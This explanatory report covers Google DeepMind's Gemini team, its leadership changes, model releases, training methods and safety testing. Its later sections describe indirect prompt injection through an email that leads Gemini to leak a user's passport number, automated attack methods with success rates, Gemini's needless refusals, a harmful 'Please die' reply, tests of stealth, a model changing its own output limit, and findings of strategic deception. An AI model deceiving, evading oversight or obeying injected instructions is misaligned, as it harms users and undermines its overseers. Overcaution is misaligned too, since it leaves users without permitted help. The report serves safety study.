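# The Google DeepMind Gemini team: how it builds, tests and reports on its models

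## The team, its leaders and its models since 2023

Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, and also the name of the chatbot app where many people first use them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds the models. Each one is a large language model, a program with many adjustable values, often billions, that takes in text and writes a continuation one token (roughly a short word) at a time. Gemini models also take in images, sound and video.

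Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, the model predicts the next piece of text or other data across an enormous collection, and the training software adjusts the values after each round of guesses to make the next ones slightly better. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to one by continuing with more questions. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and refuses. When Google releases a model, it normally publishes a model card, a short document on the model's makeup, limits, test scores and safety results. For some generations it also publishes a technical report, a longer paper on how it built the family and how the models perform.

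The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message to staff from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the laboratory's head at the time, Demis Hassabis. Many more people use Gemini without opening the app. It writes the AI Overviews above Google's search results, answers questions in Search's AI Mode, and drafts and summarises text in Gmail, Docs and the rest of Workspace, Google's office software. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would build the next generation of its own models, including those behind a new Siri, on Gemini. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Fortune reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

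### Two laboratories become one

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain started inside the company in California in 2011. DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in 2014 and left with considerable independence. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly every large language model. By 2021 the company had a conversational model called LaMDA, but did not open it to the public as a chatbot.

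After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", fearing for the company's search business, its main source of income. Google hastily announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023. In promotional material, Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March, running it on a small version of LaMDA, and in May moved it to PaLM 2, a stronger language model. Google later renamed the chatbot Gemini.

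On April 20, 2023, Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories with separate staffs and separate claims on the company's chips. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the change would speed up progress and help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) reported that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined laboratory, and that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, gave up managing large teams to become chief scientist, working with both the new laboratory and the separate Google Research division.

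Gemini was the merged laboratory's first big joint project, and its technical leaders came from both sides of the merger. Dean shared the job with Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher whom he had brought to Google in 2013. Vinyals had co-led AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

The team grew again in April 2024, when Pichai moved the remaining groups that built AI models, including those in Google Research, into Google DeepMind. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* quoted him as saying the original merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". In October 2024 the group that ran the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind too. Google's *The AI opportunity* said the move would improve feedback between the people who train the models and the people who put them in front of users. Within eighteen months of the merger, research, model training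 and the consumer chatbot all reported to Hassabis.

### Who actually ran Gemini

Two people told Reuters that Hassabis got Gemini started in 2023 and soon afterwards handed most of its management to deputies. The Reuters investigation, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), draws on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development.

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, was one of the people who gained influence. He had left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back with several of his researchers, and he joined Dean and Vinyals as a technical co-lead. The high price for what was largely a hiring decision suggests that Google thought it was far behind its competitors.

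Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, also came back to daily work on AI after ChatGPT appeared. He holds no executive title, and his influence comes from his status as a co-founder and his presence at work. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", and that Hassabis was never seen walking around the office's Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April 2026, Brin urged the laboratory to move faster. One of Cai's sources said he has also steered resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help.

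The third figure, Koray Kavukcuoglu, ended up in the strongest position. He had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team and became chief technology officer. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Pichai also gave him the new post of chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai and responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products. He moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and took a desk near Brin's, according to a Financial Times account summarised in 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026). Five people told Cai that he had overseen model development for more than a year before anyone announced it.

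### The flagship that never shipped

The arrangement looked like a success for a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model overtook its competitors, and OpenAI declared its own code red. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models, and Google fell behind again, most clearly in coding and in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

Google planned to respond with Gemini 3.5 Pro. "Pro" is Google's label for its large flagship models, while "Flash" models are smaller, faster and cheaper to run. Pichai presented the plan at Google's developer conference in May 2026 and promised the model for June. Google missed that date and a second one in mid-July. On July 16 Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding,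 Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) both relayed the story, and Southern's article mentioned that coding was part of the problem. On July 21 Google released three smaller models instead.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that progress stalled because the company had neglected coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) relays Reuters reporting in which sources also cited a shortage of computing power, disagreement among Gemini's several leads, and cumbersome internal procedures. These explanations are compatible, since a field that nobody has prioritized will get too little computing power when chips are scarce and the leads disagree about what to train. They come from insiders who would not give their names, some of them plainly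 frustrated. A Google spokesperson did acknowledge that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

In July a user posted a screenshot that appeared to show Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena, a public site where people compare models, and said that the model had disappeared after half an hour. On August 10 Google still described it as in testing. A day later IT之家, in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. The report proved roughly correct. Google announced Gemini 4 at the end of September, and Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, wrote that Gemini 3.5 Pro "never came out". This reporting doesn't make clear whether Google discarded the work or carried some of it over into Gemini 4.

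### The departures of 2026

People were leaving while the model slipped. On June 17, less than two years after the Character.AI deal, Shazeer announced that he was going to OpenAI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the exits: high-paying offers, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, frustration at being behind, and exhaustion. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

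Employees also objected to the Pentagon agreement, and more than 580 signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider it, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the agreement in June, and a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition.

On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory, including the development of Gemini 4, as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. On the same day, Dean left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean's co-founders are Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat,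 and that Alphabet is investing in the company and supplying its computing power. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat of the four founders. It left out Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Vinyals, whose departure meant that Gemini had lost all three of its technical co-leads in under two months.

Google presented the changes positively. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. A spokesperson told Axios that the leadership change and Dean's departure were unrelated (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). But Pichai acknowledged that the company had to "accelerate all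 this work".

Outsiders reacted less positively. Peter Liu, a former Google researcher, predicted that more talented people would leave, and Alphabet's shares fell by 4 to 5 percent. Peers, however, argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind from day to day. The Reuters sources support Peers on who manages Gemini, but Peers' argument does not address the loss of the technical leads.

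Staff also worried about autonomy. DeepMind had had its own chief executive since 2014, and now it had a senior vice president based at headquarters. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Yet two people told Cai that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had announced at a staff meeting on August 6 that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. The anonymous accounts could exaggerate the mood, but the new reporting line is public and is consistent with the shift the engineers described. This matters for safety because it bears on how easily a laboratory can hold back a model that its parent company wants to sell.

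### The releases

Kavukcuoglu's first flagship model arrived eight weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. As a precaution, Google gave it first to a small group of security partners. Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests, but Google called the report inaccurate. Google released the model more widely on October 13, but in the Gemini app and AI Mode it went to people who pay for Google's AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*.

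A second model, Carbon, also went to security companies before everyone else. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, dates the announcement to October 28. The model became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The July date in the table comes from Park (2026), in *Google Drops Three Gemini Models, But 3.5 Pro Is Still MIA*.

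| Model | Date | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 6, 2023 | Three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 15, 2024 | Preview; much longer inputs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 11, 2024 | Experimental release; aimed at agents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Experimental release; reasons before answering |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Put Google briefly ahead of its rivals |
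| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Preview; an update within the third generation |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Promised for June 2026 | Never released |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 21, 2026 | Smaller models; Flash Cyber for selected partners and governments only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced September 30, 2026; general release October 13 | First flagship under Kavukcuoglu |
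| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced October 28, 2026; available November 10 | Second Gemini 4 model |

The dates are not fully comparable, because Google often releases a model as an "experimental" version or a "preview" weeks or months before it declares the model finished. People can use the model, and be harmed by it, from that first release. The table gives the first public date for the models up to 3.1 Pro.

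## How a Gemini model is built and trained to behave

Google built each Gemini generation from 1.5 to 2.5 in broadly the same way. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, describes the process in some detail but omits the models' sizes and the amount of data.

### Data and architecture

The pretraining data for Gemini 2.5 came from public web pages, code, images, audio and video, and ran up to January 2025. Google removes duplicates, poor-quality material and anything that breaks its strictest safety policies. It also tries to remove questions from public benchmarks, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Matching exact phrases misses paraphrased questions, so for 2.5 the team added searches for passages with a similar meaning.

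Google trains Gemini on all these kinds of data together, rather than attaching an image recogniser to a finished text model. Software converts pieces of an image or a recording into tokens, and one network processes them in the same sequence as words. At one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes about 929,000 tokens, which nearly fills the model's one-million-token input limit. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to perform competitively with 66 tokens per frame, so about three hours of video now fit.

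Models also memorise some of their training data, which creates privacy and copyright problems. To measure this, Google gave its models 50-token openings from more than 700,000 training documents and checked whether the models continued with the original text. The 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced the original text much less often than earlier ones, and an automatic scanner found no personal information in what they reproduced. A cruder attack, which fills the input with one repeated token, made the 2.5 models produce unrelated text about 59 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of that text matched the training data.

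The network is a mixture of experts. Some of its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router scores them for each token and sends the token through the highest-scoring few. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every part of the network. Despite their name, the experts aren't assigned subjects. They and the router learn how to divide the work during training, and the division often makes no obvious sense to a person.

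Google publishes no sizes, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a model has 64 experts of 1 billion parameters (adjustable values) each, plus 6 billion shared parameters that every token uses. It stores 64 + 6 = 70 billion parameters. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses only 2 + 6 = 8 billion. The model can hold far more knowledge than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model while doing about as much arithmetic per token. However, all 70 billion parameters must stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Such models are also prone to instability in training. Google reported considerable progress on this for Gemini 2.5 but didn't explain how it was achieved.

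### Thousands of chips at once

Google trains Gemini on chips it designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). For Gemini 2.5 it used several "pods" of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. Groups of chips work on different batches of data, then combine their results and update the model together before any of them starts the next step. This keeps every copy of the model identical, but it also lets one broken machine hold up all the others.

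At this scale, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Under the older system, each interruption could stop training for ten minutes or more until healthy machines were available. For Gemini 2.5, Google's engineers changed the software to drop the faulty group of chips and continue with the rest. The switch took tens of seconds, and training then ran at about 97 percent of full speed until the group recovered.

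Silent data corruption is a worse fault, because the chip keeps running but gets its sums wrong, and the errors spread to the whole model at the next update. On earlier runs, engineers could take many hours to find the machine responsible, and they then had to redo the steps it might have spoiled. The newer software immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the intermediate results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is roughly one training step in 6,700.

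### A million tokens of context

The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once. Gemini 2.5's window of one million tokens can hold all of *Moby Dick* or a large body of code. Google first demonstrated recall over such lengths with Gemini 1.5, using a "needle in a haystack" test. Researchers hid one sentence in a very long text and asked the model to find it, which it did more than 99 percent of the time.

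A single out-of-place sentence is fairly easy to find, however. In a harder test, MRCR-V2, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro supports inputs of a million tokens, it scored only 16.4 percent at that length, compared with 58.0 percent on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The cheaper 2.5 Flash did slightly better at a million tokens, scoring 21.0 percent. Two months earlier, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had reported 82.9 percent at one million tokens on a previous version of the test. Most of that difference probably comes from the change in the test, not the model.

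Joel Zhang, an independent developer, saw the same limit when he had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game in 813 hours, and a second run with an improved setup took about half that time. But once its record of past moves grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions and made fewer new plans. Google called the observation anecdotal, but it is consistent with the test scores.

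### Cheaper models through distillation

Google uses distillation for models of Flash size and below. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. After "The soup was too", for example, the teacher might give "hot" a probability of 50 percent, "salty" 30 percent and "cold" 10 percent, so the student learns about several plausible continuations. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google keeps only a limited number per position.

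Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 58.1 percent for 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the previous generation. Distillation can't account for the whole improvement, because Google also changed the data, the architecture and the later training.

### Learning to reason

Older Gemini models began their answer straight away. In December 2024 Google released an experimental model that first wrote out a chain of thought, and it later built this "thinking" into all of the 2.5 models. The models learn to think this way through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that has to pass a test. For other tasks,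 a second model grades the attempts. Nobody needs to write out the correct reasoning, but the method also rewards any shortcut that passes the check.

Developers can limit how many tokens the model uses for thinking, and Google found that higher limits led to higher accuracy on mathematics, coding and science tests. 2.5 Pro scored 88.0 percent on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 17.5 percent for 1.5 Pro.

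Deep Think develops several possible solutions in parallel and criticises them before settling on an answer. In July 2025 an advanced version solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. For this version Google had added training on theorem-proving data and given the model a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

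Subscribers got a faster and weaker version of the model that had earned gold. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, reports that this version scored 60.7 percent on the same Olympiad problems, which is a bronze-medal grade. Regular 2.5 Pro scored much lower, at 31.6 percent, even though its figure came from picking the best of 32 attempts and Deep Think's came from a single one.

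### Policies, raters and red teams

Google's content policies for Gemini prohibit six kinds of output: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google also wants Gemini to fulfil any request it can without breaking these policies, and to avoid assuming bad intent when it must refuse. These aims conflict in practice because the easiest way to avoid a harmful answer is to refuse.

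Safety training starts when staff and automated tools collect prompts that provoke bad replies, including needless refusals. They then produce better replies for the model to imitate, and people correct some of these by hand. Google says its method is loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model revises its answers according to written principles.

Reinforcement learning follows, with two sources of reward. Human raters compare several replies to the same prompt, and Google trains a "reward model" to predict their preferences, so that it can score far more replies than people could read. A "critic", another model with a written marking scheme, also grades replies. Google can change the critic more quickly because revising the marking scheme doesn't require new ratings. Both models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment, and Gemini can learn to give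 replies that score well because of their mistakes.

Red teaming looks for failures that this training missed. Specialists at Google try to make the model misbehave, and Google also automates the work. Some Gemini models write attack prompts, others score the replies, and the attackers use the scores to improve their prompts. The system produces thousands of useful examples an hour. Its attacks got dangerous content from 1.5 Pro 43.5 percent of the time and from 2.5 Pro 24.3 percent of the time. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, since these prompts are designed to cause failures. The attacker, target and judge are all versions of Gemini and may share blind spots, which is a good reason to keep the human testers.

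### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection needs separate treatment because the user is the victim. Suppose an attacker sends a user an email containing an instruction to forward the user's passport number to the attacker. When the user asks Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow the attacker's instruction as though the user had given it.

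Google's researchers attacked Gemini in this scenario for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Writing injections by hand is slow, so they automated it. In the "actor critic" attack, a model writes an injection, gets feedback on how close it came to success and tries again. "Beam search" adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise the chance of success. "Tree of attacks with pruning" (TAP) generates scenarios such as role-play, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones. It uses only Gemini's visible replies.

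The table gives the share of 500 test conversations in which the best injection from each method stole the information, according to Google.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than its predecessor against TAP, and Google says this is because elaborate stories can be more effective against a more capable model. For Gemini 2.5, the company added "model hardening" (Google DeepMind, 2025), in which it generated many successful injections and trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. Attack success rates fell a great deal, but two of the three attacks still worked on 2.5 Pro more than 60 percent of the time. Google attributes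 the difference between Pro and Flash to Pro's greater capability, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Pro resisted TAP better than Flash did.

These figures are close to the worst case because the attacker gets many tries. But real attackers adapt too. SecurityWeek, covering the research, reported that attacks adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences did better in 16 of 24 cases. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may do little against a determined attacker.

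Google accepts that training won't be enough to stop prompt injection. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes five protections that Google adds around the model. Google uses classifiers to look for malicious instructions, adds reminders for Gemini to stick to the user's task, and filters out suspicious links. Gemini also asks for confirmation before risky actions, and Google notifies users when it has blocked an attack. In April 2026 Google said it has to keep working on prompt injection and can't simply solve it.

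Outside tests have had mixed results. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from various companies. An attack counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with 8.5 percent of attempts succeeding, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least, with 0.5 percent. The 8.5 percent is much lower than Google's own figures because it averages over all attempts, including poor ones, so only the ranking is informative here.

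Gemini 4 seems to be harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which is built on office tasks, is the only benchmark known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, and even if it is right, some attacks still succeeded. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists training as one of several protections, along with safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts.

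### Where the training has failed

In February 2024, Gemini's new image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. Within days, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google Search, blamed two mistakes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player, for example, would not always produce the same type of person, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. In both cases, Google applied a sensible correction too broadly, and testing with ordinary historical prompts should have caught the first mistake. Google let the generator produce pictures of people again that August, with a newer image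 model.

In the second case, in November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for coursework about older people when it told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die." Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. This does not explain why Gemini gave the reply, which makes the case harder to learn from than the first. Reinforcement learning makes bad replies less likely but does not rule them out. If 950 million people each got ten replies a month and one reply in ten million went this wrong, there would be about 950 such replies every month.

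Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on Google's automated content-safety tests, which count how often replies break its content policies. The model card for the preview version, in spring 2025, showed violations up by 4.1 percentage points for text prompts and 9.6 points for prompts with images. Google later revised the tests and compared both models with 1.5 Flash. For English text, the violation rate was 12.7 points lower with 2.0 Flash but only 8.2 points lower with 2.5 Flash. In other languages, it was 7.8 points lower with 2.0 Flash and 1.1 points higher with 2.5 Flash. Google reports only these differences, so outsiders can't tell what the underlying rates are.

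Google explained that the 2.0 models had refused too many harmless requests and that it had trained 2.5 to be more helpful. The instruction-following scores support this, since 2.0 Flash was 13.2 points worse than 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash was 13.6 points better than 2.0 Flash. Staff who read the flagged replies found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious, and that the real safety losses came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing. Google's claim that violations rose only in creative contexts is harder to check, and automated attackers got slightly more dangerous content from 2.5 Flash (26.9 percent) than from 2.0 Flash (25.2 percent). Deep Think moved the other way, with 16.3 points fewer text violations than 2.5 Pro but a 9.9-point loss on following instructions, which Google attributed to refusals of harmless requests. Google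 still seems largely unable to reduce violations without increasing needless refusals, or the reverse.

In September 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Gemini's under-13 and teenage versions "high risk". It found that both were essentially the adult product with extra filters and could still give children unsafe material about sex, drugs and mental health. Google replied that it has special safeguards for under-18s and had added more after finding that some of Gemini's responses did not work as intended. It also suggested that the reviewers had tested features that minors can't use. It did not address the central criticism, that it should have designed a product for children instead of adapting one for adults. In November 2025 Common Sense Media judged Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

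## How Google tests Gemini for severe risks and decides on release

Google has a separate procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework, for dangers that are rarer and much larger than the everyday harms covered by its content tests. It published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. It also covers AI research done by AI, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

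### The thresholds

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of capability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it.

| Area | What a model at the CCL can do | Recommended security |
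|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past (and people have already used it to do so) | Level 3 |
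| AI research: automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels set out how well a model's parameters should be protected from theft, and follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A thief could remove the safeguards that Google trained into the model. Google added Level 2+, which gives extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or an amount of money, so the people applying the levels have to rely heavily on their own judgment.

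Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the CBRN TCL when its help creates a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. Another TCL covers a model's stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to discover and use facts about its deployment). A model reaches this level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

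The stealth TCL was previously a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which had almost the same wording. It was one of two misalignment CCLs in version 3, which also added a CCL for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The other, Level 2, described a model that might undermine human control even while Google monitored its outputs and reasoning. Version 3.1 turned Level 1 into a TCL and dropped Level 2.

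This is less of a weakening than it looks, because the old misalignment levels were exploratory and Google had attached no release criteria to them. A model at a TCL doesn't need a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. But Google now has to assess the remaining misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from use inside the company. Dropping Level 2 is harder to defend, because Google now uses the AI-research CCLs to mark the point where misalignment could become severe, and a model could become good at hiding its behaviour before it can automate a research team.

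### From testing to a decision

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific attacks and failures. Testers try to give the model the software tools and computing time that a capable attacker would use, because a model on its own can look weaker than the systems people will build with it. To assess how much a model could speed up AI research, Google also looks at how much its own work has sped up, because it reasons that nobody outside will try much harder than Google does to use its models for this.

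Each CCL has an alert threshold set below it, which should give Google warning before a later model reaches the CCL. When a model crosses the threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may move the threshold instead if it thinks the model is still far from the CCL.

A model passes if it reaches no CCL or TCL. If it reaches one, Google adds safeguards such as safety training, monitoring, identity checks and account bans, tests them, and estimates the remaining risk. For a CCL, Google also writes a safety case. An internal governance body then accepts or refuses the release. Google repeats the full assessment for an updated version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the earlier one.

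### The results up to Gemini 3

Google DeepMind tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities before it had a safety framework. In March 2024 its researchers published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception, cyber attack, the ability to spread and sustain itself, and reasoning about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged some early warning signs.

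Gemini models first crossed alert thresholds in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the one for cyber and, in August, 2.5 Deep Think crossed the one for CBRN. Google found that Deep Think gave real help with some stages of some attacks and said it needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the CCL. It released the model with extra safeguards and an internal safety case. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

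Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, didn't even reach the CBRN alert threshold, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), although it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and about the same on troubleshooting virology experiments. Google had changed its framework between the two models. The old CCL depended on whether a model could substantially increase a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Google considers the new measure closer to real-world harm, and its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and offered little that was new or complete enough to act on. But the change makes it hard for outsiders to see a trend from one model to the next.

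In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. These challenges cover single steps of an attack, such as writing a program to exploit a known flaw. Google had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google concluded from these results that the model had crossed the alert threshold but not reached the CCL. It concluded the same about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had stronger cyber abilities, according to a passage from the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas.

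Manipulation is harder to test because testing it requires human subjects. Google recruited 610 people for an experiment in which some talked to a chatbot told to persuade them and others read flashcards with common arguments. It measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate money or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect than the flashcards on most measures, but not a significantly larger effect than 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than 2.5 Pro did. In tests of AI research ability, its combined score on a set of engineering tasks stayed well below the alert threshold.

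Google's misalignment evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro had 11 tests of situational awareness and four of stealth. In one test, the model has to notice that a setting limits how much it can write, then change that setting to finish its task. The model passed three of the awareness tests and one of the stealth tests. But outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

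### A safety case built on inability

Google DeepMind had published this reasoning in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight already stops nearly all employees from sabotaging their company. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require proving that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

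For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months checking the argument. They praised Google for publishing it and stating it clearly, but rejected the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code. Both were accidents in which nobody hid anything. CrowdStrike's update caused far more than $1 billion in damage, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, though Knight's loss was below it. If normal checks can miss an honest mistake of that size, they might also miss a deliberate act.

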